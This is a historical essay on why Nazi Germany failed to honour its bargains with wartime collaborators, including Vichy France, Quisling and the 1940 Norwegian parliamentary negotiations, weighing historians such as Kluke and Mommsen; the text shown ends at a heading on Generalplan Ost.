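# Why Nazi Germany broke its bargains with collaborators

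## What did collaborators expect from Germany, and in what sense were the bargains broken?

During the Second World War, governments, parties and individuals in other European countries collaborated with Nazi Germany. Some helped under duress, and some for pay or office. In 1940 and 1941 Germany looked likely to win the war, and many helped because they wanted a tolerable place in the Europe that would follow. Those who hoped for political gains, such as a peace treaty, independence or power at home, mostly got little of what they wanted.

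Germany took its European empire in under three years. It occupied the Czech lands in March 1939 and western Poland that September. Denmark and Norway followed in April 1940, then the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and more than half of France by the end of June. German armies overran Yugoslavia and Greece in the spring of 1941 and invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June. Hirschfeld, in *Hitler's War Aims*, cites an estimate that about 180 million non-Germans lived under some form of German occupation by the end of 1941.

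### How Germany ruled

Germany had no single system for ruling these territories, which Hirschfeld attributes partly to Hitler's indifference to administration and his habit of making ad hoc decisions. Four forms of rule were common. Germany annexed some land outright, above all western Poland, and expelled hundreds of thousands of Poles and Jews from it, leaving hardly any room for a bargain there. In Norway and the Netherlands, and from 1941 in Ukraine and the Baltic region, Hitler installed a Reichskommissar, a German civilian governor who answered directly to him. Generals ran military administrations in Belgium, northern France, Serbia, southern Greece and the rear areas of the Soviet front. Elsewhere, existing or new client governments held office under German supervision, as in Denmark, Slovakia, Croatia and the France of Marshal Philippe Pétain, whose government sat in Vichy.

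A collaborator might deal with several German bodies at once. Hitler's chancellery drafted his decrees and had much say in which ministers and governors saw him. The Foreign Office handled the client governments through envoys such as Otto Abetz, the ambassador in Paris. Heinrich Himmler's SS ran the police and the settlement of conquered land, and recruited foreign volunteers for its own army, the Waffen-SS. The regular army governed the military zones and wanted quiet, labour and supplies from them. From July 1941, Alfred Rosenberg, a Nazi party ideologist, headed a ministry for the occupied eastern territories that nominally supervised the civilian governors in the former Soviet lands.

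### Governments and movements

Stanley Hoffmann drew the usual distinction between two kinds of collaboration in 1968, as the online encyclopaedia EHNE explains. In state collaboration, a government works with the occupier, willingly or not, to keep order and keep the economy running, which the occupier also wants. In collaborationism, individuals and movements help the occupier out of conviction. The two overlap, since many convinced fascists saw themselves as patriots protecting their country.

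According to EHNE, the governments hoped for a more honourable position in a German-dominated Europe, for the survival of their independence, or for a revision of the frontiers that the peace treaties after 1918 had drawn. The historian Philip Morgan, whose book *Hitler's Collaborators* covers the five western countries defeated in 1940, thinks the central question they faced was the one quoted in the Catholic Herald's review: "What do you do when you have lost a war?" In the summer of 1940 it was reasonable to think that Germany had won, and nobody knew how long the occupation would last.

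The fascist movements wanted power, and a say in how Europe was run once the war was over. Hitler generally did not favour them, although they shared much of his outlook. Morgan argues that this was because they aspired to an equal and half-independent role in the New Order, the Nazi name for postwar Europe under German domination. EHNE notes that Berlin also had little practical reason to turn to extremists as long as the established politicians and civil servants kept order and kept the deliveries coming. Of Morgan's five countries, only Norway got a wartime government formed by a native fascist party, and the French fascists forced their way into Vichy's cabinet only in the last year of the occupation.

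Germany, for its part, got a great deal. It drew food, industrial goods, workers and soldiers from these countries, and local police and officials did work for which it had too few people of its own, including the arrest and deportation of Jews. The main cases looked like this:

| Collaborator | What they offered | What they hoped for | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vichy France (Pétain, Pierre Laval) | Administration, police, goods, workers | A peace treaty, return of prisoners of war, intact territory | No treaty, some of the prisoners, occupation of the whole country from November 1942 |
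| French fascist parties (Marcel Déat, Jacques Doriot) | Propaganda, volunteers for the Soviet front | Power in a fascist France | Office for a few of their leaders, very late |
| Vidkun Quisling, Norway | A ruling party, volunteers | A sovereign Norway under his rule, at peace with Germany | The title of minister president in 1942, under a Reichskommissar |
| Anton Mussert, Netherlands | A party, volunteers | A self-governing Dutch state in a league of Germanic peoples | The title of leader of the Dutch people, without a government |
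| Flemish National Union, Belgium | Administrators, volunteers | Flemish self-rule | Administrative posts, and a more pro-German rival that eclipsed it |
| Ukrainian nationalists | Auxiliaries and political support in 1941 | An independent Ukraine | Arrest of leading figures, and a Reichskommissar |
| Andrei Vlasov, captured Soviet general | A Russian army against Stalin | A non-communist Russian state | A role in propaganda, then a small army in the last months of the war |
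| Slovakia | Troops, deliveries | A state of its own | A state until 1945, under German supervision |
| Croatia | Troops, raw materials | A large independent state | A state, with German and Italian troops in it |
| Denmark | Food, industrial goods, quiet | Its king, parliament and courts left alone | Most of this until August 1943 |

The last three rows differ from the rest, and any explanation of the disappointments higher up has to account for them too.

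### Three meanings of a broken bargain

People say that Germany "broke its bargains" with these collaborators, and the phrase covers three different situations.

*Reneging* means breaking a promise. In an example that did not involve collaborators, Germany reneged on its non-aggression treaty with Denmark by invading in April 1940, less than a year after the two countries signed it. To show reneging, a historian needs evidence of who promised what, on what conditions, and evidence that they failed to do it.

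A *vague promise* sounds like a commitment but leaves out the details needed to check it, such as a date, an amount or a list of powers. Some promises are vague through carelessness, but the ones that matter here were deliberately vague, because that kept the other side helping while the promiser gave up nothing. When Hitler met Pétain at Montoire in October 1940, they agreed on collaboration in principle and left the terms open.

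A *one-sided hope* is an expectation that Germany never endorsed. Ukrainian nationalists proclaimed a state in June 1941 without German consent, and the league of Germanic peoples was Mussert's own idea. Such people had reason to feel cheated, especially if German officials had encouraged them in private, but Germany broke no promise by refusing them.

Much of the record consists of vague promises and one-sided hopes. Hitler made it clear during the war, Hirschfeld writes, that he would not anticipate the political shape of the future Europe, and the collaborationists' hopes of genuine partnership met a brusque refusal. Germany therefore reneged outright less often than the reputation of Nazi promises might suggest. We still need to explain why it dropped the promises it did make, but where collaborators had only hopes, why they went on believing is at least as much of a puzzle as Germany's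 conduct.

### Norway, June to September 1940

The negotiations over a new government for Norway come close to plain reneging, and a good part of the paper trail survives.

King Haakon VII and Johan Nygaardsvold's government left Norway on 7 June 1940 to continue the war from Britain. They were still the lawful authorities but could not govern the occupied country. An Administrative Council ran the civil administration. The Supreme Court had appointed it on 15 April with German agreement, according to the Norwegian Government's *Administrative Council in Oslo 1940*. Josef Terboven, Reichskommissar since 24 April, ranked above the council. Germany now wanted a proper Norwegian government with some claim to legality, which required the presidium, the small group of presidents who led the Norwegian parliament, the Storting.

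Øystein Sørensen, professor of history at the University of Oslo, wrote *Svik 1940?* ("Betrayal 1940?", 2023) about what the presidium did next. In the university's interview *Norway in 1940*, he describes people who were willing to sacrifice the King and the government to protect democratic institutions and avoid pure Nazi rule. France was collapsing that week. They reasoned that if Germany won the war, the King would never come back anyway, and if it did not, a Norwegian administration would at least make the occupation more bearable.

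The terms are in the Norwegian Labour Party's own account of the period, *Beretning 9. april–25. september 1940* (1945). The party had an interest in presenting its people favourably, and the Gestapo had taken its central board's minutes. But the account reproduces the main documents, including several that reflect poorly on the party's negotiators.

On 13 June the Germans presented an agenda for a session of parliament. The members were to depose the government and the royal house, exclude colleagues who had gone abroad, and elect a new government with wide powers. In return, under the same document, once parliament had passed these measures by the constitutional majority, Terboven would announce that Hitler had recalled the Reichskommissar and appointed a plenipotentiary in his place. The next day the Norwegian flag would replace the German one in front of the parliament building. The deadline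 was the evening of 17 June.

The chief German negotiator, Dellbrügge, said that if the Norwegians refused, Germany would regard itself as still at war with Norway, and his own people would move into the ministries on Tuesday morning. Over four days the Norwegians proposed one formula after another in which the King would be unable to act, or a council would stand in for him, without anybody deposing him. Dellbrügge rejected them all. On 17 June Pétain asked for an armistice, and late that night the Germans declared the talks over. After midnight Ingolf Christensen, the chairman of the Administrative Council, went back and offered to propose that the presidium ask the King to step down.

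That reopened the matter. In the text of 18 June, the presidium agreed to put a resolution to parliament that would withdraw recognition from the Nygaardsvold government and give the functions of both government and King to a new Council of the Realm (*riksråd*). It also agreed to ask Haakon to give up his constitutional role for himself and his house. In a further declaration, which became known only in September, it promised to seek a vote removing the royal house if he had not complied within fourteen days. A letter to Hitler added that the presidium made its proposal trusting that the German occupation regime would change correspondingly.

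The Norwegians received their reply orally. On 24 June Dellbrügge told them that Hitler had "taken note" of the arrangement. This fell short of approval, although the party's account treats it as such. Dellbrügge added that Germany was willing to withdraw the Reichskommissar, provided the two sides agreed on the new form of government, and that this should happen as soon as possible. When the Norwegians asked what the change would amount to, he spoke of "a much milder and weaker form of control".

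The second part of the deal concerned Quisling. He had proclaimed himself head of government on the day of the invasion and lasted less than a week, and most Norwegian politicians wanted nothing to do with him. Sørensen told the University of Oslo that one of the presidium's conditions was that Quisling should have no power. In *Riksrådsforhandlingene II*, Jacob Worm-Müller (1941) says that the Germans offered to keep Quisling in Germany for the rest of the war if the negotiators would accept one member of his party, Nasjonal Samling, on the council, and that the negotiators secretly accepted. Worm-Müller sat on the board of the Liberal Party and was broadcasting from London against the occupiers, so his account alone would be weak evidence of German motives, but on this point it fits what Sørensen says and what happened next.

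The request to abdicate went to the King on 27 June, after the Germans had insisted on changes to its wording. He refused on 3 July. Then very little happened for two months, and parliament did not meet.

On Saturday 7 September Dellbrügge summoned the presidium to meet that afternoon. He said that Hitler himself had taken the matter up again and that the requirements had changed. The Reichskommissar would stay for the time being, alongside the council, and Nasjonal Samling would have three seats instead of one. The demand to remove the King still stood in full. If the Norwegians declined, the alternatives were rule by German commissioners or a government of Quisling's people. Worm-Müller (1941), in *Riksrådsforhandlingene IV*, adds that the arrangement to keep Quisling in Germany had lapsed, and that the return of the parliament building, planned in June as a ceremony with flags, was now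 being treated as a question of office space.

The presidium still went on negotiating. On 10 September the party groups voted separately and provisionally. They rejected the outright removal of the King by 80 to 50 but accepted, by 75 to 55, his suspension until a peace settlement. The second vote was not binding, as Archontology's *Norway* points out, because it was advisory, fell short of the two-thirds needed to change the constitution, and took place before some twenty members from the north had arrived. The German authorities nevertheless declared later that parliament had deposed the dynasty by a two-thirds majority.

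By now the Norwegians had learned to ask for written assurances. Christensen, whom both sides had accepted as head of the future council, sent Terboven a list of eight. They included government under Norwegian law, no German interference in internal affairs, no German censorship, equal treatment of the political parties and an amnesty for political prisoners. Another official, Müller, replied on 17 September. He granted every point but made each promise vague by adding that it held only so far as the interests of the German Reich allowed. The presidium objected, but in the next version the reservation had moved to the introduction, where it covered every point.

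The Labour group voted 41 to 25 to accept even this, on condition that the agreed list of council members stayed as it was. But after a telephone call with Hitler, Müller had already asked for a different minister of justice, although his side had expressly approved the list. All the party groups refused, and the talks ended on 19 September. On 25 September Terboven dissolved every party except Nasjonal Samling and appointed ministers under his own control. Nine of the thirteen came from Quisling's party, according to the Storting's *When dictatorship supplanted democracy*.

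In the University of Oslo interview, Sørensen says that the deal the presidium thought it had made in June turned out to be provisional, and that the Germans did not respect it. The promise to withdraw the Reichskommissar supports both points. It was a real promise, put in writing on 13 June and repeated aloud on 24 June, but it was conditional on votes that parliament never held. Germany could have argued that it was therefore not bound, but the reason Dellbrügge gave in September was that Hitler now required something else. If Worm-Müller is right, Germany more clearly broke its undertaking about Quisling. Other parts of the June understanding were weaker from the start. Dellbrügge spoke of the greatest possible freedom and independence for the Norwegian people, which committed Germany to nothing measurable. The presidium also hoped to keep the throne open for the King's grandson Harald,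 but the Germans had not agreed to this, and Hitler refused it at once.

It is less clear whether anyone on the German side meant the June terms when they were offered. Terboven said in his speech of 25 September that the purpose of the talks had been to extract an admission of guilt from the old parties, and Worm-Müller believed him and called the talks a sham. But Terboven had just failed to get an agreement, and it suited him to say that he had never wanted one. The online chronologies *July 1940* and *September 1940*, minor sources that give dates without documents, suggest that he had. According to them, Terboven tried in July to get Quisling exiled, Hitler turned him down on 11 July, and Terboven was still advising Hitler against Nasjonal Samling on 4 September, a day before Quisling himself saw Hitler. If those dates are right, Terboven, the negotiator's superior, probably did want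 roughly what had been offered, but Hitler did not.

Sørensen also has an answer to why the presidium kept trying. Norwegian politicians had grown up with compromises that held. In 1905 Sweden was much the stronger power militarily, and it let Norway leave their union by agreement and then kept to the agreement. The presidium expected a strong neighbour to behave like that again. Being the stronger party, then, does not by itself make a state break its word, and the wider German record needs a more specific explanation. Five candidates are open to test:

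- Hitler refused to commit himself to political settlements before final victory, the end of the war on German terms.
- Nazi racial plans left no room for lasting agreements with the conquered peoples.
- Rival German agencies made promises that they had no power to keep.
- The war economy took so much from the occupied countries that Germany had nothing left to give them.
- Collaborators lacked leverage, meaning anything they could still give, withhold or damage that would have made Germany keep its word.

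## Did Hitler refuse to bind himself before final victory?

German officials often told collaborators to wait until Germany had won the war, when it would settle the peace treaties, the frontiers and the question of who governed what. According to this explanation, the delay was Hitler's own policy, and collaborators got so little because he would not commit himself before victory.

An early promise had disadvantages for Germany. If Hitler had promised French Morocco to Spain in 1940, he could not later have used it to reward France or kept a naval base there for Germany. The French, who still had an army in Morocco, would have been furious when they found out. Germany would have gained only the help that Spain would not have given without the promise. If a collaborator was going to help anyway, out of fear or conviction or because he had no way back, Germany gained nothing by promising him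 anything. Germany could also expect better terms from everybody once it had won the war.

A leader who expects to win soon has reason to put off promises even if he does not intend to cheat anyone, so his motives are hard to judge from outside. Collaborators would have heard the same answer from Hitler whether he was hiding his plans for Norway or France to avoid making enemies or had not yet made up his mind.

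### The meeting of 16 July 1941

Hitler set out his reasoning most openly at a meeting less than four weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union. Those attending included Hermann Göring; Alfred Rosenberg, who was about to become minister for the eastern territories; Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel of the armed forces high command; and Hans Lammers, the head of Hitler's chancellery. Martin Bormann, who ran the Nazi party's chancellery, recorded the discussion in a top-secret note, *Martin Bormann's Minutes of a Meeting at Hitler's Headquarters (July 16, 1941)*.

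A newspaper in Vichy France annoyed Hitler by calling the war against the Soviet Union Europe's war. He took this as a hint that other European states wanted a share of the proceeds, and he responded that Germany should not announce its aims at all. Declarations were unnecessary, he said, because "wherever our power extends, we can do everything", and Germany could do nothing beyond that range anyway.

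Taken literally, the argument is too strong. People under German power could still hide grain, work slowly or join the partisans, and a promise might have persuaded some of them not to. Hitler allowed for this a moment later, saying that Germany did not want to make enemies of any people prematurely. But he proposed only a cover story. Germany would say that it had been obliged to occupy an area, keep order and supply food, and would act as if it held only a mandate, a temporary right to administer the place on behalf of others. He told those present to be clear among themselves that Germany would never leave.

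Hitler reduced this to two rules. The first was to do nothing that might obstruct the "definitive regime", the permanent order Germany meant to set up, and to prepare for it in secret. The second was to present Germany as a liberator. He added that Germany had likewise said nothing about its aims in Norway, Denmark, Holland and Belgium, and that it would be clever to continue.

The minutes leave little doubt about the plans he was hiding for the east. Germany would clear the Crimea of everyone but Germans. Galicia, the whole Baltic area and the German settlements on the Volga would become part of the Reich. Hitler also planned to annex Finland, which was fighting on Germany's side, as a federated state, and wanted "great caution" in preparing for this. Relations with Romania, another ally, were good, but he wanted Germany to draw its frontiers on the assumption that relations might worsen,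 because it should not depend on other people's goodwill. He also said Germany should never rest its position on particular individuals, and recommended British treatment of the Indian princes as an example.

This summary comes from one participant, Bormann, who could choose what went into it. Still, he was writing for the people who had to carry out the policy, and he had no obvious reason to make Hitler look more devious than he was. The document has no similar detail about the west. It records Hitler's statement that he had concealed his aims in Norway and Belgium, but not what those aims were.

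His claim to have said nothing there was also inaccurate. On the morning of the invasion, 9 April 1940, Germany had assured the Danish and Norwegian governments in a memorandum that it did not intend, then or later, to infringe their territorial integrity or political independence. In June, Dellbrügge had offered the Norwegians the withdrawal of the Reichskommissar. Hitler's representatives were willing to reassure people and even to make offers about the near future, but they were silent about the permanent arrangement.

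### October 1940 and the meeting at Montoire

The Moroccan example is close to a choice that Hitler really faced. By the autumn of 1940 Britain had not given in, and Germany had postponed invading it. According to Paul Kluke, in *Nationalsozialistische Europaideologie* (1955), a study of what the Nazis meant by "Europe", Hitler could carry on the war in the Mediterranean and Africa or turn against the Soviet Union. He needed France only to stay passive if he went east, but he needed it as an ally in the Mediterranean because it had a strong fleet and a colonial empire. He already had Italy as an ally and also wanted Spain, which controlled the land approach to Gibraltar.

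Italy and Spain both wanted French territory as their reward. Mussolini claimed Tunisia, Corsica and Nice, and Franco claimed French Morocco and western Algeria. Pétain's government hoped to keep its empire after the war, and this hope was useful to Germany. In September French forces at Dakar, in West Africa, had beaten off an attack by the British and the Free French, and they would have had less reason to do so again if Germany had already given the colonies away. A firm promise to Franco could therefore have driven French Africa towards the British, while one to Pétain would have deprived Mussolini of much of what he had gone to war for.

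Mussolini evidently saw that risk. In his *Letter to Adolf Hitler, October 19, 1940*, reproduced by Biblioteca Fascista (2013), he warned that the French hated the Axis more than before, did not consider themselves beaten, and were in touch with London through Lisbon. He had an obvious interest in saying so five days before Hitler was due to see Pétain, but Kluke also describes French contact with London through Madrid and Lisbon.

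Hitler met Franco at Hendaye, on the Spanish border, on 23 October 1940. Rickard (2007), in *23 October 1940*, writes that Franco's demands were so unrealistic that he clearly did not intend to enter the war, and Hitler left disappointed. In the secret protocol that followed, Hitler was prepared to promise Spain Gibraltar. Spain would also receive African territory "in principle", but only after England's defeat, as part of a general settlement, and to the extent that France could receive land of equal value elsewhere. The protocol left open whether Spain would get Morocco.

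The next day, at the railway station of Montoire, Hitler told Pétain that the German peace would not be one of revenge and that France would take the place due to it. He gave no dates, frontiers or numbers of prisoners. On 30 October Pétain announced on the radio that he was entering on the path of collaboration, which he said might soon improve the lot of the prisoners, lower the cost of the occupation and loosen the boundary between the occupied and unoccupied zones. Pétain had supplied these details himself, so the French public heard a more definite promise than Hitler had made.

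The German authorities meanwhile told editors to keep their coverage of the Montoire meeting vague. The *Völkischer Beobachter*, the Nazi party's newspaper, had given the meeting a headline on 25 October, according to Calvin University's list. But in confidential press circulars quoted by Kluke, the authorities told editors not to attach too much importance to it. Editors were to print nothing that might offend the French at that time or make Germany look like the champion of French interests. The authorities also banned any statement that readers might take as a promise. On 6 November they barred the press from discussing a new Europe, and told editors that Germany was fighting primarily to defend its own vital interests.

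These circulars are good evidence because they were written at the time for internal use, with no thought of how a collaborator or a court would read them. They show that German officials knew the difference between encouraging France and promising it something, and worked to keep the two apart.

Expulsions from Lorraine showed the French more directly where they stood with Germany. Tens of thousands of Lorrainers had to leave for unoccupied France within a few hours, with only hand luggage and no arrangements for their reception. Kluke dates this to 3 November, ten days after Hitler had spoken of the place due to France. Josef Bürckel, the regional Nazi leader who governed Lorraine, had decided that these people could not be turned into Germans. Abetz, the ambassador in Paris, later blamed Bürckel alone. Kluke does not believe him, because at about the same time the German armistice commission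 demanded that Vichy discharge all its soldiers from Alsace and Lorraine. The timing suggests a common policy from above but does not prove it.

The competing claims explain Hitler's caution in October well, but they explain less of what happened before and after. In August 1940, according to the diary of the French foreign minister, Paul Baudouin, Laval offered to bring France into the war against Britain. The commander of the German army, Walther von Brauchitsch, replied that Germany did not need French help, which would not amount to much anyway. By the following spring Hitler was no longer seriously planning a Mediterranean campaign, so the rival claims in Africa mattered less to him, but he still gave nothing. When some younger ministers in Vichy proposed in April 1941 that a renewed France should act as Europe's shield on the Atlantic, Hitler did not answer.

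Pétain tried again on 14 July 1941, when he asked for a German statement on France's position. His government had negotiated the military concessions known as the Paris Protocols a few weeks earlier. In August Joachim von Ribbentrop, the German foreign minister, had Abetz reply that the leadership was fully occupied with operations in the east and could not discuss the open questions for the moment. Kluke follows these French approaches into the spring of 1942 and finds that none of them won a German concession.

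Germany had some reason to distrust Vichy. While Hitler was at Montoire, a French professor, Louis Rougier, was talking to Churchill in London with the French foreign minister's knowledge, and on 10 November Pétain told Laval that he would never let France join a war between Germany and Britain. A promise to such a partner might have gained Germany nothing. But Kluke does not think mistrust was the real reason, and the order of events supports his view, since Brauchitsch had dismissed the French offer before Germany had tested it. A simpler explanation is that Hitler had little to gain from a treaty, because Vichy went on supplying goods, workers and police without one.

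### Quisling asks for a peace treaty

Vidkun Quisling should have been the collaborator most likely to get a binding commitment from Hitler during the war. No other friend of Germany claimed Norway, so a promise to him would not have offended a rival. He was also ideologically close to the Nazis, and their racial theory ranked Norwegians highly.

Quisling wanted a peace treaty. The King's government in London was still at war with Germany, which gave the Germans a legal ground for treating Norway as occupied enemy territory. If a Norwegian government under Quisling made peace, the occupation would lose that ground, Germany would recognise Norway as a sovereign state, and Terboven would have to leave. Quisling then planned an alliance in which Norway would join the Anti-Comintern Pact, the German-led agreement against international communism, and reintroduce conscription so that its troops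 could fight on Germany's side.

Quisling began helping Germany before he had secured anything from it. In December 1940 he spent about a week in Berlin to negotiate Norway's independence, but came home having agreed to raise Norwegian volunteers for the SS. He reasoned that Germany would have no cause to annex a country that supported it on the battlefield. Germany gave him little in return during 1941. The Norwegians who headed the ministries under Terboven received the title of minister, and Quisling's party secretariat became independent.

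In January 1942 Terboven announced that Germany would wind down its administration, and then told Quisling that Hitler had approved a transfer of power for 30 January. But by the middle of the month Hitler had decided to keep Terboven as Reichskommissar. On 1 February, with a banquet and rallies, Quisling became minister president at the head of a "national government". He called it a decisive step towards complete independence. Terboven stayed, and insisted that he would remain until Germany and Norway had made peace. The Germans held that this could not happen before the war in the east ended.

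Quisling took his treaty proposal to Hitler in Berlin on 13 February. The talks covered all the main questions of Norwegian independence and seem to have encouraged him. His position at home then got much worse when he tried to force Norwegian children into a party youth organisation and teachers into a party-run association, provoking mass protests by teachers, parents and clergy. His police arrested about 1,100 teachers in March. By 1 May the German high command was noting organised resistance to him. On 11 August Hitler postponed further peace negotiations until the end of the war. According to WWII Norge's *August 1942*, a brief online chronology, he ordered Terboven the same day to control Quisling and maintain order in Norway. Quisling also lost the right to write to Hitler directly.

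Quisling's failure to manage Norway's schoolteachers probably helped to bring about the August decision, because it made him less useful and gave Hitler less reason to reward him. But it cannot explain why Hitler kept Terboven in January, before the conflict over the schools had begun and before the new government had done anything, so it does not rule out a policy of waiting.

The events of January 1942 also nearly repeated those of 1940, when Hitler kept a Reichskommissar whom his officials had offered to withdraw. This time Germany delivered part of what it had announced, a Norwegian government led by a Norwegian, but withheld the part that would have given that government power. It is hard to say whether this was reneging, because Terboven's announcement was definite enough to count as a promise, but "transfer of power" can mean a great deal or very little.

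Hitler eventually promised Quisling, in 1943, that Norway would be free and independent after the war. It is the only known case in which he made such a promise to an occupied country. In April of that year, after the German defeat at Stalingrad, Quisling publicly attacked Germany's refusal to say what it planned for postwar Europe. Accounts differ on whether Hitler first made the promise privately that month or only committed himself in September. He therefore did make a political promise before final victory, but it required nothing of him at the time. When Quisling went to Berlin again in January 1945 and offered continued support in return for autonomy and an end to German interference, Hitler instead confirmed the destruction and forced evacuation of northern Norway. Nobody can know whether he would have kept the promise after a victory.

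### Ribbentrop's plan for a European confederation

By early 1943 Germany needed more from its allies and helpers, and more of them were wondering whether to leave. Germany now had more to gain from making them a promise, and Ribbentrop proposed one.

Ribbentrop was an unlikely person to do it, because for most of 1942 he had done more than anyone to suppress discussion of the subject. Pritz (1998), in *„Új Európa” Német propaganda és béketervek*, quotes his view that Germany could present its idea of a greater Reich only after the last military decisions, when "neither friends nor enemies have to be taken into account". When German radio planned a weekly short-wave series about the future Europe in March 1942, Ribbentrop banned it at once. His ministry also intervened against a European youth organisation that Baldur von Schirach, the former Hitler Youth leader, had founded in Vienna. The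 organisation did nothing after its founding meeting.

According to Pritz, another motive for these bans was that the Foreign Office did not want anyone else designing the new Europe. It had lost much of its influence on policy and spent much of its time quarrelling with other ministries over responsibilities. This rivalry, then, explains some of the German silence. But the Foreign Office's diplomats also felt they should offer something positive, and in autumn 1942 they set up a committee to work on European questions.

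In a memorandum of 21 March 1943, Ribbentrop proposed a confederation of European states. Its members would include Germany, Italy, France, Denmark, Norway, Finland, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Serbia, Greece and possibly Spain, and their heads of state would sign the founding act together. He argued that this would calm governments that feared being placed under German governors after the war, and would get more effort out of them in the meantime. But he wanted to delay the proclamation until Germany had won a considerable military success, so that nobody would mistake it for a sign of weakness.

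Hitler turned the plan down. In May he spoke to the Nazi party's national and regional leaders. According to Kluke's account of the summary in propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels's diary, Hitler wanted to get rid of Europe's clutter of small states as soon as possible and thought that only Germans could organise the continent clearly. On 21 May Goebbels wrote that Hitler wanted little to do with constructive plans for the coming Europe. In the autumn Rosenberg tried to launch a large programme called "Struggle for Europe", but Ribbentrop stopped it with Hitler's help, on the same ground he had used before making his own proposal.

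If Hitler had kept silent only to save bargaining power, he should have become more forthcoming when he needed more help. German propaganda did change. From 1943 Hitler's public statements referred to the European family of nations, and in January 1944 his press chief invited a renewed France to take its due place in the new Europe, almost exactly what Hitler had told Pétain more than three years earlier. But he offered nothing that would have bound Germany, and the wish to save bargaining power does not fully explain that. He may also have been protecting his prestige, if he thought that concessions after a defeat would look like begging. The May speech suggests another reason, that he did not want most of these states to exist.

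### Concealment or indecision

Kluke would easily choose between these motives. Writing in 1955 against those who presented Hitler as a European defending the continent against Bolshevism, he argued that Hitler's aims hardly changed after the 1920s. Hitler wanted land in the east and German domination of Europe. In Kluke's view, he was so sure of these aims that he could be very flexible about how to achieve them, and he misled supporters and opponents alike. The friendly words at Montoire were a tactic of this kind.

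Hans Mommsen (2000), in *The Dissolution of the Third Reich*, argues that Hitler blocked any settlement with defeated countries that might have prejudiced later peace negotiations, and avoided deciding the territorial and political questions that concerned Germany's western neighbours. Hitler told Lammers that discussion of a postwar Europe was unimportant for the war effort, and forbade work on plans for it. Mommsen describes this alongside other decisions that Hitler avoided or delayed, in strategy and in the reform of his own government. On this view, Hitler did not want to settle the future of collaborators' countries at all.

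Mommsen's source for the ban on planning is a letter from Lammers to Rosenberg dated 10 August 1944, when Allied armies were advancing through France. A leader in that situation might well call plans for a postwar Europe a waste of time, so the letter is weak evidence of what Hitler had in mind in 1940 or 1941. The press circulars are earlier. One of 9 June 1941, which Kluke quotes, told editors to avoid reflections on how the nations would live together in future, and the propaganda ministry repeatedly banned the related subject of self-rule for smaller peoples until late 1943. But an order against publishing a plan does not prove that none exists, and German offices were in fact planning a good deal. Walther Funk, the economics minister, presented a scheme for the economic New Order to the world's press in July 1940, and Himmler's staff worked on Generalplan Ost, the plan for settling the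 east. The plans Hitler discouraged were those that would have given the conquered nations a definite political status.

Kluke's evidence is also weak in places. For Hitler's private opinions, he relies heavily on records of Hitler's conversations at table, partly in the English edition, *Table Talk*, whose text historians dispute. He also uses Hermann Rauschning's book of alleged conversations with Hitler, which most historians no longer trust. But his argument does not depend on these sources, because it has firmer support.

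Showing that Germany concealed its aims requires a private German record of a definite aim from a time when Germany was telling collaborators that the question was open. Bormann's minutes meet that test for the Soviet territories. For the west, the best candidate is the record of a meeting at Göring's headquarters on 19 June 1940, an internal document later used as evidence at the Nuremberg trials. According to Kluke's summary, the plan was for Germany to absorb Norway and Luxembourg and take back Alsace-Lorraine. Five days later, Dellbrügge offered to withdraw the Reichskommissar from Norway. If the plan was Hitler's settled intention, Germany was offering to loosen its control over Norway while intending to keep the country permanently.

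But the same record has gaps that support Mommsen's view. It left the future of Belgium and Burgundy open, and said that the Netherlands might keep a certain independence. It gave Brittany its own state, an idea the Germans had dropped within months. Kluke himself remarks that victory over France had come so fast that the leadership first had to think through the political possibilities. Göring's guests may have been discussing something closer to a wish list than a programme that day. Hitler also bypassed the Foreign Office and asked a senior official in the Interior Ministry, Wilhelm Stuckart, for a proposal to annex northern France. The evidence for this is the postwar testimony of Stuckart's subordinate Hans Globke, who may have got the date wrong.

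Hitler's handling of Norway also looks improvised. Borgersrud recounts in *9 April revised* that Hitler tried Quisling, the Administrative Council and Terboven in turn within about two weeks of the invasion. If he had had a finished plan for Norway, he would hardly have begun this way, or have approved a transfer of power in January 1942 and withdrawn most of it within weeks. Italy is another example. In November 1942 German propagandists had orders to describe the Italian sphere in the Mediterranean as inviolable. After Italy left the war the following September, Goebbels and Hitler were soon considering attaching Venetia to the Reich.

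Neither historian's emphasis fits the whole record, because the record covers two questions. One was whether a country would be independent of Germany again. The other was whether German control would take the form of annexation, a protectorate or a client government with its own flag. Hitler seems to have left the second question open for years in much of the west, and Kluke concedes that Hitler gave little thought to administration or constitutions. On the first, most of the private evidence suggests that he did not intend to allow independence. In March 1942, for example, Goebbels recorded Hitler's view that Germany had to exclude France for good as a military and political power, and the following month that the talk of collaboration was meant only for the moment. The main exception is the 1943 promise to Quisling.

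When Germans told collaborators that everything was still open, this was partly true, because the details were undecided. But Hitler had in all likelihood ruled out independence, which Pétain and Quisling cared about most. He had good reason not to tell them, since they went on helping while they waited for an answer.

It is also doubtful that the wait would ever have ended. Mommsen thinks that once Hitler had decided on a war of racial annihilation against the Soviet Union, peace lost its meaning for him and he began to think seriously of permanent warfare in the east. Hitler came close to saying so on 16 July 1941, when he told the meeting that there must never again be a foreign military power west of the Urals, even if Germany had to fight for a hundred years to prevent it. This may have been a figure of speech. But if Hitler meant it, there would never be peace in the east, which Germany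 had made a condition of Quisling's treaty.

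## Did racial plans rule out a lasting settlement?

Hitler had probably decided against independence for most of the countries he occupied, and many historians attribute this to Nazi racial policy. In the east, the Nazis meant to remove most of the population and settle Germans on the land. In the north-west, they considered the Norwegians, Danes, Dutch and Flemings "Germanic" peoples and meant to absorb them into a larger Reich. The New Order therefore had no place for the national states that some collaborators wanted. On this explanation, even a signed treaty would not have lasted long after a German victory.

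The historian Mark Mazower built *Hitler's Empire* (2008), his history of the whole occupation, around the part of this idea that concerns the east. Ziemann's review, *The Book of the Week* (2008), explains the argument by comparison with overseas colonies. In Africa and Asia, a few European settlers lived among far more local people and had to compromise with them. In the conquered east, the Nazis wanted complete and permanent Germanisation, which meant making the territory German through settlement, expulsion and killing. They saw no reason to reach a long-term accommodation with people they intended to remove, or even to give them limited legal protection. They also claimed to be taking back land that the Teutonic Order, a medieval order of German knights, had settled centuries before.

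Ziemann praises the wealth of information in Mazower's book but thinks it does not make clear its central link between resettling ethnic Germans and occupation policy in general. This is a real difficulty, because moving German farmers into western Poland does not obviously explain what happened to a politician in The Hague. To explain that, we have to look at what the Nazis planned for each region.

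### Generalplan Ost

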